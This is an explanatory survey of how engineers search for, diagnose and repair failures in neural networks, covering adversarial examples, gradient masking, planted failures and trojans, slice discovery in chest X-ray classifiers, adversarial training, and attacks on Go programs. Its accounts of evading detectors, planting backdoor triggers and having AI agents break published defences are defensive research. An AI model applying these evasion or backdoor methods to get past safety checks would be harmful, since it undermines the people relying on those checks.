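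The gradient can also vanish. Suppose the small network first rounds each input to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change near (0.7, 0.1) then has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. But (0.76, 0.1) rounds to (0.8, 0.1), which gives a score of 0.05 and a wrong answer. The rounding keeps PGD from finding the failures but doesn't remove them, which researchers call gradient masking. A better search ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient but includes it when it checks the answer.

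Researchers measure the outcome of a search as robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network gets right and for which the search finds no failing image in the ball. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 steps, for networks trained with a refined version of a single-step search. Their robust accuracy was 51.31% under PGD with 50 iterations and 42.43% under AutoAttack, a suite of several searches, so PGD missed failures near about 9% of the test images. Networks trained with the plain version of the single-step search got 84.89% of ordinary images right, but their robust accuracy under AutoAttack was zero.

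Carlini and Wagner (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, 2017) examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and got past all of them. One method gave the network an extra class for altered images. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the adversarial examples made for the original, undefended network. When Carlini and Wagner ran their search on the defended network, it succeeded every time, and the average change to the image was only 10% larger than for the undefended one.

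Another method used a separate detector, whose output D was positive when it considered an image altered. Carlini and Wagner combined the two networks into one function. It kept the classifier's scores Z₁ to Z_N and added one more:

Z_(N+1) = (D + 1) · max(Z₁, …, Z_N).

If the highest class score is positive, the extra score exceeds it exactly when the detector raises an alarm. An image that the combined function assigns to a wrong ordinary class therefore fools both the classifier and the detector. The search found such images every time.

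Five of the ten methods provided no extra robustness against a search designed for them, three provided a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Carlini and Wagner warned that the most obvious loss function often made a detector look much stronger than it was. Tramèr's later theorem gives a general reason to doubt reports of very robust detectors.

According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 relied on gradient masking, and researchers broke all seven. By 2025, researchers had shown that more than thirty peer-reviewed defences were ineffective. Adversarial training has held up better, though it lowers accuracy on ordinary images and does not protect against every kind of change.

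### What current leaderboards show

AutoAttack reduces the risk that a researcher picks a weak search or sets it up badly. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts. Two are versions of PGD. One uses the usual loss, and the other uses a loss based on differences between class scores, which avoids the problem in the three-class example. The third part searches for the nearest point where the class changes. The fourth, Square Attack, does not use gradients, so it can work despite some gradient masking.

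The leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack to compare networks, and accepts results from searches designed for a particular network when they find more failures. It restricts which kinds of network may enter, because a standard suite is unreliable on some designs. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives the leaders as of July 2026:

| Images | Allowed change per value | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
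|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 steps | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4 steps | 78.80% | 62.12% |

For about 18% of the test images, the leading CIFAR-10 network thus classifies the original correctly but misclassifies a slightly altered version that the search found. For another 75%, it classifies the original correctly and no search has found a failure. Robust accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper limit on the true value, while certified accuracies from exact verifiers are lower limits.

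The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the table may not show the best current methods can do. It also covers only one measure of distance. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that the robust accuracy of ten networks fell by an average of 23.5 percentage points in the worst case when the search could use several measures of distance.

### Grading a search with planted failures

An engineer can estimate how many kinds of failure a search has missed by planting some and counting how many it finds. Suppose the engineer plants 50 kinds, and the search finds 40 of them along with 120 natural kinds. If natural kinds are as easy to find as planted ones, the search has found about 80% of the natural kinds. That means there are about 150 in total, and the search has missed about 30.

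Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, used planted failures to grade the searches behind 13 published defences. For each test photograph, their method works like this:

1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
2. Sample many points well inside the ball around the photograph, and at least one on its surface.
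3. Train a new last layer that puts the inner points, including the photograph, in one class and the surface points in another. If it separates them perfectly, each surface point is now an adversarial example.
4. Run the original search on this new network and check whether it finds a failure.

A search passed if it succeeded for at least 95% of the photographs. Eleven of the 13 searches did not pass. One succeeded for only 4% because a bug let part of the network change during the search. After the team fixed the bug and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the search succeeded every time. It then reduced the real defence's robust accuracy from the published 60% to at most 1%.

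Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the search tried to change the network's answer instead of moving away from the correct label, so it sometimes corrected a mistake. The test could not reveal this flaw because the test network's answer always matches the correct label. In the other, the planted failures were so easy to find that random points hit one for more than 75% of the photographs.

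Zimmermann and colleagues advise testing a search on very small failing regions first, then enlarging them until the search finds nearly all of them. If random sampling finds about as many at that size, passing the test is little evidence that the search works well.

### Counterexamples built to escape

To catch faulty verifiers, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024, *SoundnessBench*) planted failures that are as hard to find as possible. They trained 26 small networks on random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers and planted one counterexample in each of ten balls per network.

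Training had to make the network misclassify the planted points but correctly classify every other point that PGD found, and these aims conflicted. Two techniques made it possible to achieve both. At the planted points, the wrong class outscored the correct one by only a tiny margin, because a larger margin made the points easier to find. Training also kept using the points that PGD had found in the last 300 rounds, because fixing only the newest ones tended to bring old failures back.

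Zhou's team then searched each ball using AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps. The searches found counterexamples in 54 of the 260 balls (21%) and missed those in the other 206. On one network with 25 inputs and a ball of radius 0.5, the planted points were on average 0.00026 from the nearest correctly classified point. A cube extending 0.00026 in each direction would fill about 10⁻⁸² of the ball's volume.

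The benchmark exposed bugs in three verifiers. Two, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, shared a library that handled one type of layer incorrectly, and its developers have since fixed it. The third was the 2023 version of Marabou. Ordinary searches had found no failing inputs, so without the planted points nobody could have told these false proofs from real ones.

### Do planted failures resemble natural ones?

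The estimate of 30 missed kinds assumed that the search is as likely to find natural failures as planted ones. If it is only half as likely, the 120 kinds it found are 40% of 300, and it missed 180. An engineer cannot directly check this assumption.

Planted failures can be harder to find than natural ones. The planted counterexamples in SoundnessBench occupy tiny regions, while measurements by Paiton and colleagues suggest that errors near real photographs often fill broad regions. A search that finds few of the planted counterexamples may still find many natural failures.

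Planted flaws can also be easier to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues planted 12 "trojans" in an ImageNet classifier by changing a small share of its training data. A smiley-face patch made the classifier answer "bullfrog" in 96% of cases, and a fork anywhere in a photograph made it answer "cicada" in 31%. Casper's team notes that networks tend to learn such associations especially strongly. But when given an image containing a trigger, 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that influenced the answer still mostly struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector did.

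The team also compared how well methods that create images from scratch helped people identify the triggers. The search through a generator's latents did best of the seven earlier methods, but the team still saw much room for improvement. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which built on this work, acknowledges that not all real bugs resemble trojans and calls the test a basic sanity check.

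If a search misses planted failures of a certain kind in any of these tests, it will probably miss similar natural ones too. A good score shows only that the search can find failures like those someone thought to plant.

### Where to spend the search budget

Every restart takes computing time, so it helps to know where more searching is likely to find failures. AutoAttack runs each search only on images for which the earlier ones found nothing. *Auto-ART* describes a quick screening measure that ranked ten networks much as AutoAttack did, in about a thirtieth of the time. An engineer could use such a measure to decide which networks to search fully, though ten is a small sample.

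Most of the recent work on search budgets concerns language models. *ProbeLLM* (2026), for example, tries to find as many recurring kinds of failure as possible with a fixed number of tests. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, asked how to choose questions for further testing when none has failed so far. They had a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, answer 5,694 questions five times each, and none of its answers to 4,923 of them were unsafe. A program then used the results to predict which of those 4,923 questions were most likely to fail later.

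When the first model generated 150 new answers to each of the 4,923 questions, it gave at least one unsafe answer to 790 of them. The 10% of questions that the program had ranked highest included 25.4% of those 790, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice. For a second model, the top 10% included 18.7% of the questions with unsafe answers. Choosing the questions most similar to those that had already failed worked almost as well on the first model.

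For a photo classifier, which always gives the same answer for the same photograph, the equivalent would be to run more restarts on photographs that resemble those where a quick search found a failure. This could find more failures with the same amount of computation, but it would leave fewer restarts for finding failures unlike any seen so far.

### AI agents that search for failures

Designing a search for a particular network used to require an expert. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could do it. They collected 51 implementations of published defences for image classifiers, plus 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. For each defence, an agent received the code and 1,000 images. It succeeded if it altered the images within the allowed limit and reduced the classifier's accuracy to less than half its original value.

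The agent had to complete four steps. The best model on the published defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this far:

| Step | Defences completed, of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended network on an image | 31 |
| Make a gradient available | 22 |
| Make a single gradient step work | 13 |
| Run PGD successfully | 11 |

It therefore broke 21% of the published defences. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the simplified ones, breaking 75%. Many of the failures had little to do with the search itself. For instance, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow software library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent never found a way around this.

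These models date from 2024 and early 2025. AI has since become far better at programming, and the task suits agents because a program can check every result, so current agents would probably break many more defences. But an agent that runs PGD still searches only the ball it is given, and its failure to break a defence proves no more than a person's failure would.

Another agent looks for broader weaknesses. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, call their system SAIA. It investigates which features of an image a classifier depends on, and needs only the classifier's scores:

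1. Propose a hypothesis, such as "the classifier recognises teachers by the classroom behind them".
2. Generate or edit images to test it, and revise it in light of the scores.
3. Generate one new set of images that should score high if the hypothesis is right, and another that should score low.
4. If the scores of the two sets do not differ enough, start again with what the test revealed.

SAIA usually stopped after two to four rounds. Its developers graded it on 130 models in which they had planted a known dependence, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores to birds away from a beach. Its conclusions improved as it tested and revised them.

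On real models, SAIA found that CLIP, a widely used image model, relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Neither finding is a failing input, since a model can score lower without the cue and still give the right answer. But the second suggests that an engineer should test the detector on photographs of people crossing the road away from crosswalks.

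## What can an engineer learn from the failures that were found?

An engineer who has found 500 misclassified photographs still has to diagnose the failures, which means finding a cause they share. If many of the photographs show frogs on pale backgrounds, the engineer can expect errors on other photographs like them, including ones nobody has taken yet. One diagnosis can therefore cover far more failing inputs than any search could list, though it describes them only roughly.

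Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, surveyed published failures and found three common causes:

- Something irrelevant usually accompanies a class in the training images, and the classifier relies on it.
- A kind of image is rare in the training set.
- The training labels for a kind of image are often wrong.

### A classifier that relied on chest drains

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on X-rays. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The radiologist then checked every image of a collapsed lung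 in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them.

The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a random image with the disease a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Pneumothorax images | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

The overall figure looks good because it mostly reflects patients whom doctors had already treated. The network did worst on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

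Even the good result for treated patients is uncertain. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that the labels in ChestX-ray14 come from radiology reports, and that some images taken after treatment still have a positive label. The network may therefore have been marked correct for calling some lungs collapsed when they had already recovered.

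Oakden-Rayner's team also found examples of the other two causes. One network detected 98.1% of hip fractures but only 91.1% of one less common type. In a collection of bone X-rays, only 60% of the images showing degenerative joint disease were labeled "abnormal". A network trained on those labels had an AUC of 0.76 for that disease, compared with 0.91 overall.

In each case, an expert had to notice the subgroup or label it by hand. This is slow, and it misses any subgroup nobody thinks of.

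### Slice discovery, step by step

An error slice is a group of inputs that people can describe and on which the classifier errs much more often than elsewhere. X-rays of collapsed lungs without drains are one example. Slice discovery programs look for such groups automatically. Domino, an early and influential one, carries out the first three of these steps:

1. **Embed the images.** A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar numbers. Domino uses CLIP, which can also embed phrases, so the program can measure how well a phrase fits an image.
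2. **Group the errors.** The program looks for clusters of images that have similar embeddings, the same correct class and the same answer from the classifier. A setting determines how much the errors count relative to visual similarity.
3. **Describe each group.** The program averages the embeddings in the group and subtracts the average for the whole class. It then picks the phrase that best fits what is left. For a group of frogs on pale backgrounds, the subtraction removes "frog" and ideally leaves "pale background".
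4. **Test the description.** The engineer collects fresh images that fit the description and measures the error rate on them.

The first step, computing embeddings, limits what the later steps can find. Many programs use the classifier's own last layer as the embedding. In Domino's tests on photographs with trained classifiers, this choice was nearly 15 percentage points less precise than using CLIP. The gap was much smaller when the classifier relied on a misleading cue, since it then has to represent that cue internally. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that training teaches networks to ignore irrelevant variation, so clusters of embeddings can miss failures caused by subtle differences in how the image was taken.

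Even simple clustering sometimes reveals a subgroup on which a classifier often fails. When Oakden-Rayner's team clustered the pneumothorax images by the network's internal numbers, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error one. On the bone X-rays, the same method barely separated the subgroups.

### How sure can the engineer be of a group?

Suppose a classifier gets 500 of 10,000 test images wrong, an error rate of 5%. A slice discovery program returns a group of 200 images, 80 of which are errors, and describes it as "frogs on a pale background". The error rate in the group is 40%, compared with 420/9,800, or 4.3%, for all other images. The standard error of the 40% is

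√(0.4 × 0.6 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points,

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 47%.

If the true rate were 5%, a group of 200 chosen without looking at the errors would typically contain about ten errors, give or take three, and would almost never contain 80. But the program did look at the errors, so it could have picked out 80 misclassified frogs, leaving similar, correctly classified frogs in other groups. In the extreme case, a program could put all 500 errors in one group, which would have an error rate of 100% but wouldn't help explain the errors.

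Searching many groups also produces false finds. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of images, the errors are scattered at random, and a program checks 1,000 groups of 20 images. Each group has a 1.6% chance of containing four or more errors, at least four times the average rate. About 16 groups will therefore look like error slices even though none exists.

The engineer can require stronger evidence for each group. To keep the chance of even one false find below 5%, the standard Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the 1,000 groups. Each group then needs at least seven errors out of 20. But this threshold would miss a real slice with a 20% error rate more than nine times in ten.

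Fresh images avoid much of this trouble. The engineer could collect 200 new photographs of frogs on pale backgrounds, without first checking how the classifier does on them. If it gets 24 wrong, the estimated error rate is 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7.5% to 16.5%. The weakness is real, but much smaller than the original 40% suggested. If it gets only 11 wrong, there is no good evidence that pale backgrounds cause trouble. An engineer who tests many descriptions this way still has to correct for the number tested, but that is usually far smaller than the number of groups the program searched.

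### Recovering slices that researchers already know

To measure how well these programs work, researchers need classifiers whose error slices are already known. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each, a trained or simulated classifier did badly on one slice because of one of the three causes. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the phrase it ranked first described the slice correctly in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the cause.

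Domino therefore missed most of the slices even in these tests, and its developers warn that such tools could give engineers a false sense of security. When a misleading cue caused the errors, Domino also did worse on photographs than simply sorting the images by their correct class and the classifier's answer.

Later papers usually report precision@10. For each known slice, this is the fraction of the ten most typical images in the best-fitting discovered group that belong to the slice. An engineer looking for unknown slices would not know which group fits best, so the score somewhat overstates how useful the method would be to them.

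*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) starts with descriptions instead of clusters. It is designed mainly for object detectors, which locate objects within an image. A language model generates descriptions of conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night", using general knowledge and captions of the images. A second model scores how well each object fits each description. The program keeps a description if errors are more frequent on objects that fit it better.

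To test this, three researchers defined 42 slices from the errors of five models, and annotators spent 1,500 hours finding the matching objects. On the detection slices, GH-ESD reached a precision@10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method, HiBug2. A language model judged that 74% of GH-ESD's 102 descriptions matched a known slice, compared with 36% of HiBug2's 3,666.

The benchmark was easier than real use in one respect. Zhang and colleagues replaced every error outside the known slices with the correct answer, which removed the scattered errors that tend to produce false finds. Their standard test keeps a description if errors rise steeply in any one stretch of the data, even a stretch of only five objects, where chance alone could produce the rise. A stricter version that tests for statistical significance did about as well and remained stable after a correction for the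 number of descriptions.

In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (February 2026), Liu, Bhatia and Fetit extended Domino for medical images to use radiology reports and metadata, such as the angle of the X-ray. They planted one failure for each of the three causes and repeated each experiment 100 times with newly trained classifiers. The last column of the table gives the slice's share of all misclassified images, which is the share an engineer would see without grouping them.

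| Planted cause | Images only | Images, reports and metadata | No grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading link between pneumothorax and medical devices | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Too few side views of enlarged hearts | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Wrong labels on frontal views | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

Grouping helped most with the rare side views. Grouping by metadata alone scored 0.91 on them, because the metadata records the angle of each image. With wrong labels, grouping by images alone did no better than no grouping, and adding all the other information lowered the score. These scores are optimistic, because the slice made up a fifth of every test set and the team reported the best of up to five groups.

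The framework explains a group by finding words that are more common in the reports and metadata of its images than in those of correctly classified images. For the medical devices, it found words such as "tube" and "line". For the wrong labels on frontal views, it found "portable", which makes sense only to someone who knows that portable machines take frontal X-rays.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, May 2026) requires a special kind of classifier, a concept bottleneck model. This first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "lake background" or "medium size", and then works out the class from those predictions alone. CB-SLICE identifies the concepts that most affect the wrong answers, clusters the misclassified images by their scores for those concepts, and uses the concepts to describe each cluster. These are the precision@10 scores for models that learned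 concepts and classes together:

| Images | Known slices | CB-SLICE | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land birds on water, water birds on land | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| CelebA | Blond men, women with heavy make-up | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| MetaShift | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| MNIST-Sum | Two particular pairs of digits | 1.00 | 0.41 |

The descriptions can also add a missing cause to an obvious diagnosis. When a classifier trained on Waterbirds mistook some land birds for water birds, the combination of size and background explained the errors better than the background alone. Most training images show land birds on land and water birds on water, but the classifier still got about 80% of land birds on water right. In one slice that CB-SLICE found, the classifier had also wrongly predicted "medium size", and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are water birds.

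CB-SLICE can identify only causes that are among the labelled concepts. An engineer with an ordinary classifier would also have to train a concept bottleneck model, which may fail on different images than the original classifier does.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Domino scores 1.00 on Waterbirds in Zhang's experiments but between 0.53 and 0.72 in Konforti's. One likely reason is that Konforti's team did not use the standard validation images, in which bird and background are not linked, so the known slices are common.

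### Do the tools help people find the cause?

A group of images is useful only if someone draws the right conclusion from it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people do, using 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 photographs in which an object detector often missed an object, such as a train or a giraffe. For each group, the student wrote down what kind of image the detector had trouble with.

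Some groups came from Domino and others from PlaneSpot, a program that Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. The rest were random samples of the detector's errors. Johnson's team then looked for other images that fitted each description. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the detector's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than usual for that object. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

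| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the hypotheses were wrong, and an engineer who acted on one of them could waste months collecting the wrong images.

The students could not tell which of their hypotheses were correct by how well they fitted the images. Of the hypotheses that matched at least 15 of the 20 images in a group, 60% were correct, about the same as the 61% for all hypotheses based on the two programs. This can happen because the programs select for errors. Suppose a detector misses 10% of trains, by day and by night. If a program shows ten missed trains that all happen to be in the dark, "trains at night" fits every picture, even though the detector misses trains just as often by day.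 The students also often disagreed about what a group showed, and all three who saw it gave the same explanation for only a quarter of the groups from the two programs.

In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) got a worse result for Domino with a much stronger classifier. They collected new images to match Domino's automatic descriptions for six ImageNet classes, such as "banana" and "broom". The classifier failed on 7% to 9% of the new images, compared with 11% of the original test images for those classes, so the descriptions had not identified anything especially difficult. The failure rates for the new images already exclude descriptions that made no sense, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal". Depending on the version of Domino, a third to three fifths of the descriptions were nonsensical or did not mention the object.

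The two studies are less contradictory than they look. Johnson's team used a small detector that made many errors, and people wrote the descriptions. Gao's team used a classifier that made only about six errors per class on the available images, too few to reveal many real patterns when Domino divided the images of each class into five groups.

Gao's own tool, AdaVision, lets people test a hypothesis as they form it. A user types a description, such as "stop sign", and the tool retrieves matching pictures from a collection of five billion. The user marks some of the classifier's failures, and the tool looks for more pictures like them. In a study with 40 people, this feedback helped users find nearly twice as many failures as searching by description alone. They found, for example, that Google's object detector missed stop signs partly covered in snow. On new images that matched AdaVision's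 descriptions for the six ImageNet classes, the strong classifier failed 28% of the time.

Later tools also include a way to test hypotheses about where a classifier fails. *LADDER* (2024) uses a language model to suggest features that the classifier may depend on, then measures whether the error rate is higher on images without them. *VISLIX* (2025) lets users define a slice in their own words and see its error statistics. These checks can expose a bad hypothesis before anyone acts on it, but they are weaker if they use the same images the hypothesis was based on. The main experiments with GH-ESD and CB-SLICE measure how well the programs recover known slices, so they do not show whether people now reach correct conclusions more often.

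### Testing a suspected cause

The description of a real slice can suggest the wrong cause. Several studies found that chest X-ray classifiers performed differently on men and women, and researchers suspected that anatomical differences were the reason. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) applied slice discovery to pneumothorax classifiers and again found a dependence on chest drains. In one of its two datasets, 23% of the men without a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 15% of the women. When the researchers balanced the test set so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference in performance was no longer statistically significant.

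The same method found a cue that nobody had reported. For atelectasis, another lung condition, the classifier did worst on healthy images with ECG cables. Olesen and colleagues needed to label only 100 images from each of the worst and best groups, because the program had already separated them. Cables appeared in 95% of the images checked from the worst group and 10% of those from the best.

But images with and without drains differ in other ways too, such as the patients' other diseases. A more direct test changes only the suspected cue in an image and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, instead removed the disease and kept the cue. If a classifier still predicts a pneumothorax when only the drain is left, it must be relying on something other than the collapsed lung.

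They trained an image generator on 487,680 chest X-rays. For each image, they marked the collapsed area that the generator should replace with healthy lung and the drain that it should leave unchanged. They had to mark the drain because the generator, too, had learned to associate drains with collapsed lungs. An earlier editing method without such marks sometimes removed the drain along with the disease.

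| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on images where drains nearly always indicate pneumothorax | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Trained on other data, and also to outline drains and collapsed areas | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The second classifier serves as a control. If the editing had just produced strange images, both classifiers should have failed badly. The second classifier's smaller drop could mean that it still relies on drains a little, or that some of the edits were poor. Editing also made the test much larger, producing 628 images with a drain and no pneumothorax, while the real test set contained only 16.

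The same method showed that a COVID-19 detector had learned to recognise the source of an X-ray. All its positive training images came from one source and all its negative ones from another. It scored 99.1% on ordinary test images but 5.5% after Pérez-García and colleagues removed the signs of disease and left the rest of the image nearly unchanged.

These experiments tested for false alarms. To test for the more dangerous error, missing an untreated pneumothorax, an engineer would remove the drain and keep the collapsed lung.

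*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes programs that search for a revealing edit by altering an image until the classifier changes its answer. If a smile detector changes its answer when the mouth changes, it is using the right feature. If it does so when a watermark becomes more visible, it has probably learned a shortcut. The edit should change one recognisable thing, because a change too faint to see would be an adversarial example and would not show which feature the classifier relies on.

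Editing is less useful for the other two causes. An engineer who suspects wrong labels can have people relabel a sample of the slice, and one who suspects a missing kind of training image can count how often it occurs in the training set. In *Failure Atlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted training examples for image generators and linked many of the generators' failures to rare ones. They caution that adding more examples might not fully fix a failure.

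Pérez-García's team acknowledges that an edit can always introduce unwanted changes. Their method also relies on people to study the training data and guess what might go wrong, so it can test the chest drain as a cause only after someone suspects it.

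## Does repairing the known failures remove the unknown ones?

A repair changes a classifier so that it gets known failing inputs right. It also corrects undiscovered failures if they have the same cause as the known ones. Retraining the classifier on misclassified images of frogs with pale backgrounds may help it with other images with pale backgrounds, but probably not with snow-covered stop signs.

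Suppose the classifier with 500 errors on 10,000 test images fails for these reasons:

| Cause | Failure rate | Expected errors in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Pale backgrounds | 3% | 300 |
| Unusual camera angles | 1% | 100 |
| Wrong training labels | 0.5% | 50 |
| 1,000 rare causes, 0.0005% each | 0.5% | 50 |
| Total | 5% | 500 |

Completely repairing the two largest causes lowers the failure rate from 5% to 1%. Repairing the wrong labels as well halves it to 0.5%. Only about 49 of the 1,000 rare causes appear in the test, so repairing all 49 barely lowers the rate, from 0.5% to about 0.48%. Good and Turing's estimate gives the same figure, because about 48 causes appear exactly once and 48/10,000 is 0.48%.

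The engineer would need about 139,000 test images to see half of the rare causes. If the same 0.5% came from 100,000 causes instead of 1,000, the engineer would need about 14 million.

### How to measure a repair

A repaired classifier may get the repaired images right only because it has memorised them. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) therefore also require it to be right on similar inputs and to behave as before on dissimilar ones. A fair test needs several sets of inputs:

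| Test inputs | What a good result shows |
|---|---|
| Failures used in the repair | The repair took effect |
| Failures of the same kind, kept out of the repair | It carries over to unseen cases |
| Failures found by another tool | It does not depend on how one tool searches |
| Inputs the classifier used to get right | It caused few new errors |

The last set matters because a repair can break many correct answers. If a repair corrects 80 errors but breaks 1% of the 9,500 correct answers, it introduces 95 new ones. Accuracy falls by only 0.15 percentage points, even though 175 answers have changed.

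The engineer should also run the search again on the repaired classifier, since failures found before the repair can't show weaknesses that the repair introduced. It is also useful to compare the repaired classifier with a copy trained further without the repair, because any further training changes which images a network gets wrong, so some known failures would disappear anyway.

### Adversarial training

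Adversarial training builds the search for failures into the training itself:

1. Take a batch of labelled training images.
2. Use projected gradient descent to find an image with a high loss in the perturbation ball around each one.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on these altered images.
4. Repeat with the next batch, searching again because the weights have changed.

As a formula, training tries to solve

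min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in B(x, ε) of loss(f_θ(x′), y) ],

where θ stands for all the weights. The inner maximum is the worst image in the ball, and the outer minimum is the search for weights that do well even there. For a large network, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so the program trains on the worst image it happens to find.

On CIFAR-10, this repair works on the training images but carries over only partly to new photographs. Even the leading network on RobustBench still misclassifies about a quarter of the test images, either as given or after a small change. *Auto-ART*'s tests with several measures of distance suggest that protection against one kind of change also carries over poorly to others.

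*DeepProv* (2025) instead adjusts selected units of an already trained network. On a classifier of handwritten digits, this raised accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks from 3.5% to 73.8%, while accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 97.7% to 97.0%. Repairs made against one attack often helped against others too, but they helped less as the attacks became more complex.

### A text classifier that people tried to fool

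People can do the searching when no program can judge the answers. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, trained a classifier to decide whether the next sentence of a story injures a character. A failure was an injury that the classifier called safe. They then added three kinds of training examples:

1. Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand while trying to fool the classifier.
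2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased such examples, which gave another 12,514.
3. Contractors produced 4,904 more with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, the averages were 20 and 44 minutes. The repair roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure, but a contractor could still typically find one in under an hour.

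Ziegler and colleagues also tested each classifier on the examples that had fooled the others. The final classifier caught most of the examples that had fooled earlier versions. The examples that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier versions nearly as often, so most of its remaining failures were old ones that the repair had missed.

The repair made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. Every version of the classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 injurious examples. That is too few misses to rule out an improvement, since halving the failure rate would have reduced two misses to about one.

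The classifier was small by today's standards, with 304 million parameters. The team expected larger models to fail less often but to have the same basic problem. They also asked for better ways to measure very low failure rates, which Wu and Hilton later tried to provide.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains why training on the failures a search finds can leave others unrepaired. Users may try inputs that the search did not cover, attackers may search harder, and some failures may be too rare to find. The centre would therefore train the model to lower its estimated probability of failure, which does not require finding an example of a failure.

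### Go programs that lost again

In the board game Go, players surround each other's stones to capture them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program that beat it in 97% of games. The attacker got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the ring, a threat KataGo failed to detect. The attacker was otherwise so weak that it lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers learned to beat several Go programs the same way without a computer's help.

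In December 2022, KataGo's developer began including such positions in its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) found that the retrained program never lost to the original attacker. The researchers then trained the attacker further against the retrained program, with 8% of the computing power used for the repair. The attacker won 92% of games with a slight variation on its old strategy. Another attacker won 91% by exploiting an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones.

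Tseng and colleagues next alternated between training an attacker and repairing the program for nine rounds. The final program rarely lost to the attackers it had trained against. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing power, won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, though only 4% when it examined 4,096. The ninth-round attacker, which had more training, still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions. A Go program built on a transformer, a different type of network, lost 78% of games to a similar ring attack.

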